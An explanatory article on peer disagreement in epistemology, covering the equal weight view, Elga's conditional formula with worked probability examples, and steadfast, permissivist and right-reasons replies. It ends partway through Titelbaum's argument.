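# Peer disagreement, higher-order evidence and conciliationism

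## What a disagreement between epistemic peers is

The epistemology of disagreement is the study of what it is rational to believe once you learn that someone as capable and as well informed as you has reached a different conclusion. For example, two sisters disagree about where the piano stood in their childhood home. One is sure it was in the living room, and the other is sure it was in the den. Both are honest, and as far as either can tell, their memories are about equally good. Bryan Frances and Jonathan Matheson, who use a version of this case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), ask whether the first sister, knowing all this, can reasonably keep believing that the piano was in the living room.

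Disagreements over a medical treatment or a war matter more than the one about the piano, and scholars often face the same problem. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, mentions his opinion on how much a wish to intimidate the Soviet Union influenced Harry Truman's decision to drop the atomic bomb. He knows that other people, whom he cannot dismiss as foolish or ignorant, think the opposite.

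Kelly separates this question from two others. The first is whether endless disagreement, especially in ethics, shows that there is no fact to disagree about, as some philosophers think. Kelly's question arises only where there is a fact, as there surely is about Truman's motives. The second is whether people in groups drift towards one another's opinions. Social psychologists have found that they do, but this leaves open whether they should. Deciding what to believe also differs from deciding what to do. A doctor whose colleagues rate surgery and medication equally can suspend judgment about which is better, but she still has to make a choice about treatment, because the patient goes without surgery while she delays.

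The question of whether the sister "is being reasonable" is also ambiguous. It can be about her response to the news of the disagreement or about the opinion she ends up with. Frances and Matheson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrate the difference with a man who hears a bump in the night. He has three cats, two dogs and an old house full of noises, yet he leaps to the belief that there is an intruder. He searches upstairs, finds nobody, and concludes that the intruder is downstairs. That is an impeccable response to what he has just learned, but the new belief is as silly as the one he started with. Similarly, someone can respond correctly to the news of a disagreement and still end up with an unreasonable opinion, because she misread her evidence to begin with.

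### Credence and two sorts of evidence

There are two common ways to describe a person's opinion. On the coarser one, you believe a claim, disbelieve it (believe it is false) or suspend judgment. On the finer one, you have a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Both sisters might believe that the piano was in the living room, one with a credence of 0.95 and the other with 0.7. Philosophers often call that a disagreement too, though this use of the word is broader than the everyday one.

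Evidence can also be first-order, meaning that it bears directly on the disputed claim, or higher-order, meaning that it is about how good your evidence, reasoning or reliability is. The problem of evil is first-order evidence about whether God exists, and so is the argument that the universe must have had a cause. The fact that a competent philosopher has weighed all such arguments and believes in God is higher-order evidence, since it indicates which conclusion the arguments support. The second sister's report in the piano case is evidence of both kinds, because it is ordinary testimony about a piano and also a sign that the first sister's memory may have failed her. When two people have studied the same documents closely, each one's opinion gives the other only higher-order evidence, which is one reason why philosophers like such cases. Higher-order evidence can also arise without disagreement,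 as when a pilot learns that she is short of oxygen and so has reason to distrust her own arithmetic.

### Who counts as a peer

The term "epistemic peer" comes from Gary Gutting, who used it in a 1982 book on religious belief for people alike in intelligence, honesty, thoroughness and similar virtues. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge and justified belief.) Kelly added a condition about evidence, defining peers on a question as people who are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments that bear on it, and equal in general intellectual virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. In their edited collection *Disagreement* (2010), Feldman and Warfield describe a stricter version as the usual working assumption, in which peers share all their evidence and are equal in the abilities and dispositions needed to interpret it.

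Two people can be peers even if they are equally bad at a subject. The literature is mostly about peers who are likely to get the question right, because it is far from obvious that meeting halfway would help if neither person is good at the subject.

A rival approach drops the matching of evidence and virtues and goes straight to the chance of being right. If you think that a colleague has a 90 per cent chance of answering some question correctly and that you have an 80 per cent chance, she is your superior on it. If her chance is lower than yours, she is your inferior, and if it is about the same, she is what Frances and Matheson call your likelihood peer. Several things fix how well placed a person is:

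- cognitive ability while answering the question
- the evidence brought to bear on it
- background knowledge
- time spent
- distractions
- biases
- attentiveness
- intellectual virtues

People who match on every item will be equally likely to judge correctly, but people who don't match can be too, since a strength on one item can make up for a weakness on another. Whether two people are peers also depends on the question. A physicist may be no better than a ten-year-old at saying where the nearest coffee shop is.

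When the parties to a disagreement are plainly unequal, it is mostly easy to say whose opinion should carry more weight. In *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, Croce gives the example of someone with memory loss, who should go along with his partner about where they spent last year's holiday. Philosophers still argue over whether the worse-placed person should defer completely or treat the better-placed person's opinion as one strong consideration among others.

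The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses a pair of cases to show a complication in the idea of equal likelihood. In one, you believe that global warming is happening. You think your acquaintance Taylor is about as likely as you to judge this correctly, since she knows the expert consensus as well as you do and respects it as much. Before hearing her opinion, you also think that if she turned out to deny global warming, the odds would be 95 to 5 that you were right and she was wrong.

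These two opinions about Taylor would be inconsistent if you and she had exactly the same chance of being right, because the chance that only you are right about a yes-or-no question would then have to equal the chance that only she is. But the example only requires the chances to be about equal. Suppose you think there is a 1 per cent chance that you and Taylor disagree, and a 95 per cent chance that you are the one who is right if you do. Then there is a 0.95 per cent chance that you alone are right and a 0.05 per cent chance that she alone is, so your overall chance of being right is only 0.9 percentage points higher than hers. That is near enough to equal for most purposes, even though you are far more likely than she is to be right when you disagree, which is the only situation where the difference matters.

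The other case concerns Danny and Janice, who took the same maths classes all through school and got nearly the same grades. They often came up with different answers to a homework problem. When they did, each was right 40 per cent of the time, and both were wrong the other 20 per cent. At college, Danny works out the answer to a new problem. Before he hears Janice's answer, he thinks that if it differs from his, she is as likely to be right as he is. A conditional peer is someone you think would be just as likely as you to be right if you disagreed, so Janice is Danny's conditional peer. Taylor is a likelihood peer (or near enough) but a conditional inferior.

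In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defines peers conditionally. You count a friend as a peer about a claim if you think that, should you disagree about it, the two of you are equally likely to be mistaken. He grants that this is not the standard meaning, but argues that it would be odd to call someone a peer, however clever and well informed, if you expected her to be the one in error whenever you disagreed. The definition depends on your opinion of your friend, which may be reasonable but wrong.

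Elga also takes your estimate from before you have thought the disputed question through, whereas Danny makes his after reaching an answer. Before looking into the climate at all, you might well have given Taylor even odds. One of the main disputes between theories of disagreement is whether the confidence you have gained since then may count against her.

### Whether there are any peers

Very few real people meet the stricter definitions. King (2012), in *Disagreement*, used this to object to much of the literature. The argument that disagreement should make us sceptical needs two premises: that you must suspend judgment when you disagree with someone you have good reason to regard as a peer, and that this often happens. Philosophers had debated the first premise and mostly ignored the second, which King thinks is false.

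His case rests on how many conditions must be met. The two people must really disagree, not merely use a word in different ways. They must have the same evidence and be equally disposed to respond to it well. They must also have good reason to think that they meet all these conditions.

Two people rarely have the same evidence, even if we count only arguments, which are the easiest kind to share. King describes two veteran metaphysicians, Mike and Keith, who had similar training, publish on the same problem and have discussed it at conferences and by letter. The arguments they know overlap a great deal but are not the same. To get a match, King has to invent Peter and David, modelled on Peter van Inwagen and David Lewis, who disagreed about free will. Peter and David read the same books and articles, go to the same conferences and log the hours they spend thinking about freedom until their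 totals match, which hardly anybody does. If intuitions count as evidence, even Peter and David have different evidence, because telling someone about your intuition does not give it to him.

Equal reliability is no easier to find. Reliability can depend on logical skill, training, carefulness, bias and background beliefs. For example, someone who trusts the *National Enquirer* over the *New York Times* will be wrong more often than someone who does the opposite, even if both read both papers. King allows that one person's strengths can offset another's, but the obvious way to check is to compare track records, and good ones are hard to find for most controversial subjects. Acknowledged peers may be common in disputes over tic-tac-toe, or among beginners who know next to nothing, but those aren't the disputes that worry people.

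Other writers accept much of this. Feldman and Warfield concede that exact equality will rarely, if ever, occur. In *Disagreement*, a separate essay on everyday disputes, Matheson jokes that the only epistemic peer he has ever met is himself.

This standard may be too high. Kelly compares peerhood to being the same height. Perhaps no two people are exactly equal in height, but we can still truly say that two people are the same height. King replies that people who disagree about hard questions are often nowhere near equal. He adds that the looser the notion of a peer, the less plausible it is that disagreeing with one always obliges you to suspend judgment. Suppose two detectives, Holmes and Mason, share all their evidence in a murder case except for one clue, which only Holmes has and which proves the defendant guilty. On a loose standard they are peers, but Holmes can surely go on believing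 the defendant is guilty when Mason denies it.

That is a good argument against a blanket rule. It is a much weaker argument for ignoring disagreement, as King acknowledges, because you usually cannot tell which of you has the better evidence or judgment. He suggests that sceptics would do better with a principle that doesn't mention peers, namely that it is not rational to keep your belief if you have no reason to think you are better placed than the person who disagrees with you. He leaves open how often people are in that position and what can count as a reason.

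Frances and Matheson make a similar point with an analogy to body weight. Two people hardly ever weigh exactly the same, but if you have to seat them in a small boat and cannot tell who is heavier, you will seat them as you would if you knew they weighed the same. Likewise, they think we should treat cases in which neither party has good reason to believe that either is better placed as we treat cases of true peers, and Croce agrees. Many of these cases already count as peer cases on Elga's definition, because someone who cannot tell which of two people is more likely to be right will often consider them equally likely to be right.

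Known inequalities need not make much difference either. Matheson imagines two reliable thermometers in one room, one slightly more reliable than the other. The better one reads 80 and the other reads 74. You should trust the better one more, but you should also be less sure that it is 80 degrees than you were before seeing the other reading. He therefore treats the idealised case as a baseline, to be adjusted a little or a lot depending on how the real case differs. He does not think any general formula will give the size of the adjustment. The rarity of peers therefore limits what anyone can infer directly from the idealised examples, but it does not change the question about the sisters.

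### How the debate arose

The worry is old. Sextus Empiricus, the ancient Greek sceptic, listed undecidable dispute among the grounds for suspending judgment. The Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that if he had no more reason to suspect error in the other mind than in his own, comparing the two judgments would bring him to "a state of neutrality". In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that people who start from the same probabilities, update them by the standard rule and have common knowledge of each other's opinions cannot go on disagreeing. Kelly denies that this settles anything about peers, because it assumes that they would already agree on what any piece of evidence shows. Otherwise the subject was discussed mainly in the philosophy of religion, where philosophers asked what a believer should make of other faiths. In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, Feldman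 recalls teaching a class of students who "agreed to disagree" about religion, and asks what that tolerant attitude could sensibly amount to.

When Kelly wrote his paper, he could still describe the problem as relatively unexplored. Within a few years it had a literature of its own. Elga and David Christensen both published articles on it in 2007, and the contributors to Feldman and Warfield's collection finished their chapters in 2007 and 2008. Christensen's example of two friends at a group dinner who work out different shares of the bill became the standard case. None of these writers defended the view that you can always safely ignore a peer.

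Many participants in the debate over peer disagreement are conciliationists, who hold that you should normally lose some confidence when you learn that a peer disagrees with you. The debate now centers on four main views. On the equal weight view, the strongest common form of conciliationism, a peer's opinion counts for as much as your own. On a steadfast view, you may rationally keep your belief unchanged when a peer disagrees. On the total-evidence view, what you should believe depends on the original evidence and the opinions of peers taken together. The justificationist view holds that how much you should change your confidence depends on how well justified your belief was before you learned of the disagreement.

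## The equal weight view

Each of the other three positions rejects some part of the equal weight view. The simplest version of the view concerns a yes-or-no question. Suppose you count a friend as a peer in Elga's sense, meaning you think that if the two of you disagreed, each of you would be equally likely to be right. If you then find that you disagree, you should be 50 per cent confident that you are right. Elga holds that you shouldn't favour your own answer "even a tiny bit", whether because it is yours or because it happens to be correct.

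The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry divides the view into three claims:

- Defeat: learning that a peer disagrees with you gives you a reason to think that you are mistaken.
- Equal Weight: this reason is just as strong as the reason your own opinion gives you to think that you are right.
- Independence: any reason you have for discounting your peer's opinion must be independent of the disagreement itself.

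You can accept some of these without the rest. Someone who accepts only Defeat may think that a peer's disagreement should lower your confidence very little. Equal Weight settles how much it should lower it. Independence rules out restoring your confidence by arguing that your peer must have blundered because she got the wrong answer.

### The restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five people at dinner who agree to add a 20 per cent tip and split the total evenly. Two of them work out the shares in their heads. One becomes highly confident that each person owes $43, and the other that each owes $45. They have done this many times before and usually agree. When they have disagreed, each has been right about as often as the other. Neither is especially tired or has drunk more wine, and neither felt more or less sure than usual this time. Christensen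 thinks the friend who got $43 should now treat the two answers as about equally likely.

Most people find this hard to deny, and the case fits all three claims. The friend who got $43 could discount the other friend's answer if she had drunk too much, or if he had checked his sum and she hadn't, but not on the grounds that the share really is $43.

Arithmetic might be a special case, so Christensen adds a case that calls for judgment. Two weather forecasters have the same data, the same training and equally good records. One arrives at a credence of 0.55 in rain tomorrow and the other at 0.45. Christensen thinks that the first should lower her credence. She could reply that she can follow her own reasoning and finds it convincing, which she can't say of her colleague's. But if someone had asked her that morning which of them was more likely to have made a mistake if they ended up disagreeing,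 she would have said that they were equally likely. She also knew that if they disagreed, her own reasoning would seem convincing to her. It does, as she expected, and it is hard to see why that should change her answer.

Feldman, in a passage quoted in Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), writes that "an honest description of the situation acknowledges its symmetry" and concludes that both sides should suspend judgment. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of Matheson's work presents him as arguing that a third person looking at the dispute would have no reason to prefer either judgment. On this view, if you would split the difference between two strangers' judgments, you should also do so when one of the judgments is your own.

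### Thermometers and testimony

Defenders of the view often compare people to measuring instruments, as Matheson did with his two thermometers. Suppose this time that the thermometers are equally reliable, and that yours reads 72 degrees and your friend's reads 75. It would be silly to keep believing that it is 72 degrees because you happen to be holding that thermometer, or to conclude that your friend's is broken merely because its reading differs from yours.

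Kelly rejects the equal weight view but agrees with it about the thermometers, only because the two readings are all the evidence you have. Two jurors who disagree have both their verdicts and everything they heard in court, which Kelly thinks still counts after they have compared verdicts. The thermometer case can't show that he is wrong, because it contains nothing that corresponds to the testimony.

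Another argument starts from ordinary testimony. If a reliable person believes something, that gives you a reason to believe it too, even if you had already concluded otherwise. A peer's disagreement is therefore a reason to think that you have made a mistake. How much weight a person's opinion deserves depends on how well placed she is to judge, and peers are equally well placed, so their opinions should count equally.

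This is a good argument for Defeat. It also shows that your peer's opinion deserves as much weight as yours if we treat both as testimony. But it doesn't settle whether the two opinions are all that matters, and Kelly thinks they aren't.

### Splitting the difference

Christensen has a separate argument for moving halfway rather than just part of the way. Suppose you and a colleague, both doctors, have examined the same patient, and only two diagnoses, A and B, fit the symptoms. You have a credence of 0.65 in A and 0.35 in B, and your colleague has the reverse. You know from long experience that she is slightly more reliable than you. Christensen thinks you should treat the patient for B, and suggests imagining what you would want if you were the patient. To justify that treatment, you must be more confident of B than of A, which means moving more than halfway towards your colleague's credence.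 If a slightly more reliable doctor should move you more than halfway, an equally reliable one should move you about halfway.

The step from the slightly better doctor to the equal one is convincing. The appeal to the patient is less convincing, because a patient who can't read the test results can rely only on the doctors' opinions.

Splitting the difference means averaging your credences, not your answers. Suppose you have a credence of 0.9 that each share of the bill is $43 and 0.05 that it is $45, and your friend has these credences reversed. You should both end up with a credence of 0.475 in each answer. If you both had a credence of 0.01 that the share is $44, neither of you should start believing that it is, because you have learned nothing that supports that answer.

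Kelly points out that the view also needs credences to work in general. Without them, a theist and an atheist can compromise by becoming agnostics, but an atheist and an agnostic have no intermediate position to adopt. If the atheist's credence that God exists is 0.1 and the agnostic's is 0.5, they can both move to 0.3. Similarly, if two theists and an atheist all suspended judgment, the atheist's opinion would count for as much as the theists' combined.

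### Elga's formula

Elga's full statement of the view covers more than peers. When you find out that an advisor disagrees with you, your probability of being right should equal your prior conditional probability of being right, given the circumstances of the disagreement. In symbols, where C stands for those circumstances:

P_new(you are right) = P_prior(you are right | you disagree, in circumstances C)

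"Prior" means prior to thinking the question through and learning what the advisor thinks. It need not refer to an earlier time, since you may have made up your mind years before you met the advisor. Elga means the opinion that remains when you set aside your reasoning about the disputed question, much as you could ask what you would think of Jennifer Lopez if you ignored the tabloids.

The circumstances of the disagreement can include how much coffee each of you has drunk, how much scratch paper you had and how confident you both felt. If you thought beforehand that your friend would be the mistaken one in 80 per cent of disagreements in hot weather, and it is hot, you should be 80 per cent confident that she is mistaken now. The circumstances can't include the details of your reasoning. If they did, you would have to think the question through again to apply the formula, and the formula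 would amount only to the undisputed advice to take account of everything you have learned.

Suppose that you and your friend each get 90 per cent of restaurant bills right, that your errors are independent, and that you never make the same error.

| Outcome | Chance beforehand | Chance once you know that you disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.81 | 0 |
| Only you right | 0.09 | 0.09/0.19, about 47% |
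| Only your friend right | 0.09 | 0.09/0.19, about 47% |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 0.01 | 0.01/0.19, about 5% |

Your confidence in your answer should therefore fall from 90 per cent to about 47 per cent. It falls below 50 because you might both be wrong, which can't happen when two people disagree about a yes-or-no question. It falls further below 50 when the two people are less reliable. The students Danny and Janice were each right in 40 per cent of their disagreements, which is what you would expect from two people who are each right two thirds of the time.

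A small difference in reliability can greatly affect who is more likely to be right in a disagreement. If your friend gets 95 per cent of bills right and you get 90, then when you disagree she has about a 66 per cent chance of being right and you have about a 31 per cent chance. This is because she makes half as many mistakes as you do, and you disagree only when at least one of you has made a mistake.

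The formula also helps with an awkward variant of the restaurant case, in which your friend announces that each share is $450, more than the whole bill. Christensen agrees that you need hardly change your mind, because you have checked your answer against common sense, which is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and your friend probably hasn't. Elga counts the fact that her answer seems insane to you among the circumstances of the disagreement. Before doing the sum, you would have said that you were much more likely to be right in a disagreement like that. If she found your answer equally insane, and each of you had been right in half of your past disputes of this kind, you would be back to even odds. Bogardus (2009), who also defends the equal weight view, finds both explanations inadequate and offers his own, based on a difference between knowing something from reports and knowing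 it by direct acquaintance.

### The track-record argument

Elga argues for the view mainly by considering what would follow if you could favour your own answers. Suppose you and a friend watch a long series of horse races from equally good seats. Before learning any official results, you compare notes and find that you disagree about the winner in a hundred races. If it were reasonable to be 70 per cent confident of your own answer each time, you could conclude that you had got about 70 of them right and your friend about 30. You would have excellent evidence that you were the better judge, without checking any results. Elga thinks this is absurd. It is like testing your colour vision by looking at walls and noting that each one is the colour it looks.

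Elga takes this argument to refute every alternative to the equal weight view. It does refute, as Kelly agrees, what Elga calls the extra weight view, on which you may give your own opinion more weight than a peer's because it is yours. On that view, you could conclude from the hundred races that you were the better judge, your friend could conclude the opposite from the same races, and both conclusions would be reasonable, including that of whichever of you was worse.

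Kelly's own view is harder to attack, because he never accepts the 70 per cent. He thinks that no single figure applies to all your disagreements with a peer. Depending on the original evidence, it may be reasonable to think that your friend has made a mistake or that you have. If you come to believe that you are the better judge, it may be because you have been judging the evidence better and have noticed this. He describes a seminar where another student seems sensible at the first meeting. Over the semester the two of you disagree often, and the student's arguments strike you as flimsy and the replies to objections as weak. By the end you no longer think of the student as a peer. Kelly thinks that this can be reasonable if the arguments really are flimsy, though he admits that your own dogmatism could feel the same to you.

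Elga anticipated part of this, saying that comparing verdicts gives you no evidence that you are the better judge, even if you are. That seems right about the horse races, where you can go only on how the finish looked. In the seminar, though, you also hear arguments. Elga could allow that finding someone's arguments flimsy week after week is a circumstance that should lower your opinion of their judgement. But if the other student thinks the same of your arguments, your positions are symmetrical again, and Elga, unlike Kelly, can't break the symmetry by asking whose arguments are in fact better. The track-record argument therefore works against anyone who favours their own opinion simply because it is theirs, but it works against Kelly only if we already accept Independence.

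### What the view does not demand

Giving a peer equal weight does not always mean suspending judgment. Christensen notes that if you are very confident and your peer only just believes the opposite, you may still keep your belief after splitting the difference. For example, if a credence above 0.6 counts as belief, and you have 0.95 where your peer has 0.35, you both end up at 0.65. But this can only happen if the threshold for belief is below two thirds, so you could keep few firm convictions this way.

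A conciliationist also does not have to think that one of you has been irrational. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Christensen says he used to tie conciliationism closely to the uniqueness thesis, the claim that a body of evidence supports exactly one rational attitude. He now thinks that disagreement casts doubt on your reliability rather than your rationality. Matheson, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, also holds that a peer's disagreement gives you higher-order evidence even if the uniqueness thesis is false.

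You can be a conciliationist without accepting the equal weight view. Christensen wrote in 2007 that you should "come close to" splitting the difference, and Stewart Cohen, in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, thinks that the view "or something in the neighborhood" has to be correct. There are also far weaker principles, such as one that Christensen describes in the interview and calls Minimal Humility. Suppose you have thought about something casually for a few minutes while high, and then learn that 100 smarter, better-informed and sober people have studied it carefully and have all independently rejected your conclusion. Under Minimal Humility, you should give up that conclusion, but you could accept this principle and still stick to $43.

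Finally, a peer's opinion can make you more confident. Suppose two people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. They will both be right 81 per cent of the time and both wrong 1 per cent of the time, so when they agree, each should be about 99 per cent confident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that agreement should probably raise your confidence provided that your peers were more confident than you. That condition looks too strict. Suppose your credence is 0.9 and your friend's is 0.85, each of you is as reliable as you are confident, and your errors are independent. A plain average would lower your credence to 0.875, but it should rise to about 0.98, because she reached the same answer independently. The general version of Elga's formula also covers agreement, and he warns that giving equal weight is not in general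 the same as averaging. The rise will be smaller if your errors are not independent, for instance if you both misread the same smudged figure on the bill.

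## Steadfast views

Some arguments for steadfast views apply to both sides of a dispute, so two people could each disregard the other's opinion and both be reasonable. Others apply only to the side that judged the evidence correctly.

### Private evidence

In a passage that Christensen quotes, Peter van Inwagen argues that anyone who doesn't want to be a sceptic about all of philosophy must allow that someone can reasonably accept a philosophical thesis that equally well-qualified philosophers reject. He thinks the same about politics. The people who disagree with him know all the arguments he knows and are at least as good at assessing them, so he is inclined to think that he "must enjoy some sort of incommunicable insight" that they lack.

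Some evidence is hard to share. Telling a colleague that a premise strikes you as obvious doesn't make it strike her that way. If she lacks part of your evidence, her conclusion may be a sensible response to the rest, and not a sign that you have misread yours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Michael Huemer goes further and holds that an experience counts for more as evidence when it is your own, so you and your peer are not in the same position even after you have told each other everything.

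Feldman replied that your peer has private evidence too. In his example, two people with equally good eyesight look out of a window onto a college quad. One seems to see the dean standing in the middle, and the other seems to see nobody there. Neither can share their visual experience with the other, and each was reasonable before they spoke. But once each learns what the other seems to see, both should be much less confident.

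Van Inwagen could answer that philosophical insight is rarer than good eyesight, but he would still need a reason to think that he is the one who has it. Christensen points out that van Inwagen offers none apart from the disagreement itself. By contrast, if a friend told you that her child was the best violinist in the school, you could discount her opinion without relying on your own view of the child's playing, because parents tend to overrate their children.

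Alvin Plantinga appeals to something else that only you have, the way things seem to you. A claim may still seem true to you after you learn that a peer rejects it. He argues that every response risks error, so you can do no better than believe what seems true. This is a good defence against blame but a weaker defence of the belief, because it also seems to you that your peer is as good a judge as you are. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. It still looks longer after you measure them, but you shouldn't still believe that it is.

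### Trusting yourself

Richard Foley thinks it is a mistake to look at your own opinion from the outside, as one reading among others, as the thermometer analogy suggests. You are a party to the dispute, not a neutral arbitrator. You can't do without some basic trust in your own faculties, and since other people's faculties are much like yours, you have a reason to trust them as well. But Foley thinks disagreement can cancel this reason, because "by my lights, the person has become unreliable". Ralph Wedgwood similarly defends a bias towards yourself, because he thinks you can reasonably place a basic trust in your own mental states that you cannot extend to anyone else's.

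Enoch (2010) develops a related argument in *Not just a truthometer*. A truthometer is an instrument that shows whether a claim is true, with a known error rate. You can treat your friend as one, but Enoch thinks you can't treat yourself as just another, since you are the one who has to interpret the readings. Much of your evidence about your friend's reliability is her record of right and wrong answers, and you have to use your own judgment to decide which answers were right. When she denies something you believe, you will count that as a mistake and lower your estimate of her reliability. So unless you have a specific reason not to, you may trust yourself more than her during the dispute.

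But the mistake may be yours, in which case you will have judged your friend less reliable for being right. Christensen agrees that you can only judge from your own point of view, but writes that "the first-person perspective is not the dogmatic perspective". Your point of view includes what you know about your friend's abilities and your own past errors, and you can use that knowledge to correct yourself.

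Self-trust might also justify too much. If it lets you discount a peer, it seems to let a novice discount an expert, since the novice also has only his own faculties to rely on. Foley can avoid this result because he thinks you should defer if you have special reasons to believe that someone is better placed than you. But as Christensen reads him, he also thinks you should suspend judgment if you have special reasons to believe that someone is equally well placed. You have such reasons in the case of the friend at the restaurant, whose record is as good as yours. Foley's argument therefore supports holding firm against people you know little about, but gives little support for holding firm against a known peer. Enoch's argument raises the similar question of whether a long record of equal accuracy is a specific reason to trust your friend as much as yourself.

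### More than one rational answer

The arguments so far look for a difference between you and your peer. Permissivists say that you may not need one. They reject the uniqueness thesis, which is the claim that a body of evidence supports exactly one rational attitude to a claim. The thesis gives conciliationists a simple argument:

1. You and your peer have the same evidence but different attitudes.
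2. The evidence supports only one attitude, so at least one of you has responded to it badly.
3. You have no independent reason to think that it was your peer.
4. You therefore have a reason to suspect that it was you.

Without the uniqueness thesis, the second step fails, because you may both have responded well to the evidence. In that case, your disagreement is no sign that either of you has made a mistake. Gideon Rosen, for example, thinks it obvious that a jury can divide over a difficult case without any juror being unreasonable.

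In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly imagines that you have a credence of 0.7 in some hypothesis and a peer's credence is slightly lower. Both credences are reasonable, and you both knew all along that someone with the same evidence could reasonably be a little more or less confident. On the equal weight view, you should both change your credences when you meet, but Kelly can't see why. He thinks defenders of the view will have to say the case is impossible, which commits them to a strong claim, the uniqueness thesis, on which a body of evidence makes only one attitude rational. The thesis is most plausible for plain belief and disbelief, but the equal weight view needs it to hold for credences, and if 0.7 is the one rational credence then someone at 0.69 has made a mistake. In Bayesian terms, there would have to be a single rational set of starting probabilities, and even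 most Bayesians who put strict limits on starting probabilities reject that.

Christensen finds the uniqueness thesis attractive, and uses the two doctors with opposite credences in diagnoses A and B to show why. Suppose they disagree because one cares more about the simplicity of a diagnosis and the other about how well it fits the data, and that the treatment for A is excruciating. It would be wrong for the first doctor to order that treatment because she happens to favor A, while admitting that the evidence supports her colleague's credences just as well. She shouldn't call her colleague's way of weighing the evidence equally rational unless it generally leads to equally accurate beliefs, and if it does, she has no reason to think that her own is more accurate this time.

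He also argues that conciliationists can do without the thesis. Even if evidence permits a range of attitudes, it doesn't permit all of them, and two opinions may be too far apart for both to fall within the range. If they would fit only at its opposite ends, that is some evidence that at least one falls outside it. Permissivism is therefore most useful for defending small differences on matters of judgment, like the one in Kelly's example. It is much less help to a theist and an atheist who are both nearly certain, and it is hard to believe that the same restaurant bill could rationally support both $43 and $45.

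### The right-reasons view

In his 2006 paper, Kelly defended a view that doesn't depend on permissivism. He denied that peers who disagree are in perfectly symmetrical positions. They may be equally intelligent and well informed, but one of them may have judged this particular body of evidence better, just as one of two equally good chess players may win a particular game. To keep your belief, you need only assume that you judged the evidence better this time, and whether you are reasonable typically depends on whether you did. On this right-reasons view, whoever judged the original evidence correctly should keep their belief.

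Kelly gave two arguments that a peer's opinion shouldn't change your view. The first is about double-counting. Suppose your peer believes a hypothesis because of evidence that you also have. If someone asks for her reasons, she will cite that evidence, not the fact that she believes the hypothesis. It would be odd for you to count her belief as a further reason when she doesn't. Kelly gives the example of an insurance company that charges teenagers more because they tend to drive recklessly. If the company knew exactly how recklessly a particular teenager drove, it should ignore his age. Likewise, your peer's belief may add nothing once you have the evidence it is based on.

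Kelly did not consider this argument decisive, and there is a good reply to it. If a forensic expert examines the evidence in a murder case and concludes that the defendant is guilty, her conclusion strengthens the case against him, even for someone who has seen the same evidence. The insurance company can ignore the driver's age because it has measured his recklessness directly. You have no such measure of what your evidence supports. You can only judge it, as your peer did, and either of you could be wrong.

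Kelly's other argument allows that opinions count as evidence. Before you meet, you each have the original evidence, which in fact supports the hypothesis. Afterwards you have three things:

- the original evidence
- the fact that you believe the hypothesis because of it
- the fact that your peer disbelieves the hypothesis because of it

The two opinions carry equal weight and point in opposite directions. If they cancel out, only the original evidence remains, and it still supports the hypothesis. On the right-reasons view, you should therefore believe just what you should have believed before.

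Kelly later came to think that the opinions don't simply cancel. One reason he gave is that when they are added, a larger share of the total evidence supports agnosticism. That is doubtful, because evenly matched evidence doesn't usually have this effect. If the odds of rain are 4 to 1, and two equally reliable barometers then give opposite forecasts, the odds are still 4 to 1. Matheson has a better explanation. Before you heard from your peer, your own considered opinion already gave you some reason to think that you had read the evidence correctly. Her opinion offsets that reason, so you end up with less support for your view than you had before.

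### Actual and possible disagreement

The 2006 paper also challenges anyone who finds disagreement worrying. Philosophers have long disagreed about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two after a very reliable predictor has filled them according to its forecast of your choice. Kelly imagines another world with exactly the same arguments, where by chance everyone who studies them decides to take one box. He doubts that a student there should be any more confident in that answer than a student here, since she can see that equally able people could have found the other arguments more convincing. If everyone agreed only because a tyrant had killed those who took two boxes, their agreement would plainly be no reason for more confidence. Kelly thinks you should worry about the strength of the opposing arguments, whether or not anybody accepts them. Actual opponents are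 still useful, because people tend to underrate the case for a view that nobody defends.

Christensen replies that the possibility of disagreement shows only that you are fallible, which you knew already. Actual disagreement makes it more likely that you have made a mistake on this occasion. In the restaurant example where you and your friend each get 90 per cent of bills right, your chance of being wrong rises from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent once you learn that she has a different answer. You can't get the same information by imagining how a peer would judge the evidence, because if you have misread it, you will probably imagine her misreading it in the same way. Christensen concludes that the student in the divided world should be less confident than the one in the unanimous world.

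Christensen adds a case that shows the main problem with the right-reasons view. Suppose you work out that each share is $43, and 17 people, all brilliant at mental arithmetic, say it is $45. If only the numbers on the bill mattered, and you had added them correctly, you could ignore all 17. Christensen calls ignoring them gross irrationality. Suppose instead that each of them is only as reliable as you, at 90 per cent, that they all worked independently, and that $43 and $45 are the only possible answers. The odds against you would still be more than a quadrillion to one.

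Kelly came to accept this point. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, he describes a mathematician who, working alone, proves a famous conjecture. The proof is sound, and she is rightly almost certain of it. She shows it to her colleagues one at a time, making sure that they don't influence each other, and they all judge it unsound. Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to stay almost certain. But if she could ignore the first colleague, she would be just as confident when she reached the second and could ignore him too, and so on through the whole profession. So even the first colleague's opinion must count for something. The argument from cancelling opinions can't help her, because it works only when opinion is evenly split. Kelly now holds the total-evidence view, on which both her proof and her colleagues' verdicts count as evidence.

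### Mistakes about rationality

Titelbaum's *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015) revived the right-reasons view with a new argument. His fixed point thesis is that "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality." You can usually be wrong without being irrational, as when misleading evidence convinces you that an innocent man is guilty. Titelbaum thinks this can't happen with beliefs about what rationality requires. He limits the thesis to truths you could in principle work out by reasoning alone. If you misread a rule of rationality written on a napkin, you may be wrong about what is written there without being irrational.

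His main premise is that akrasia is irrational, meaning that no rational person has an attitude while believing that rationality forbids it in her situation. The simplest case runs as follows:

1. Suppose that rationality requires you to believe something, but also permits you to think that it forbids that belief.
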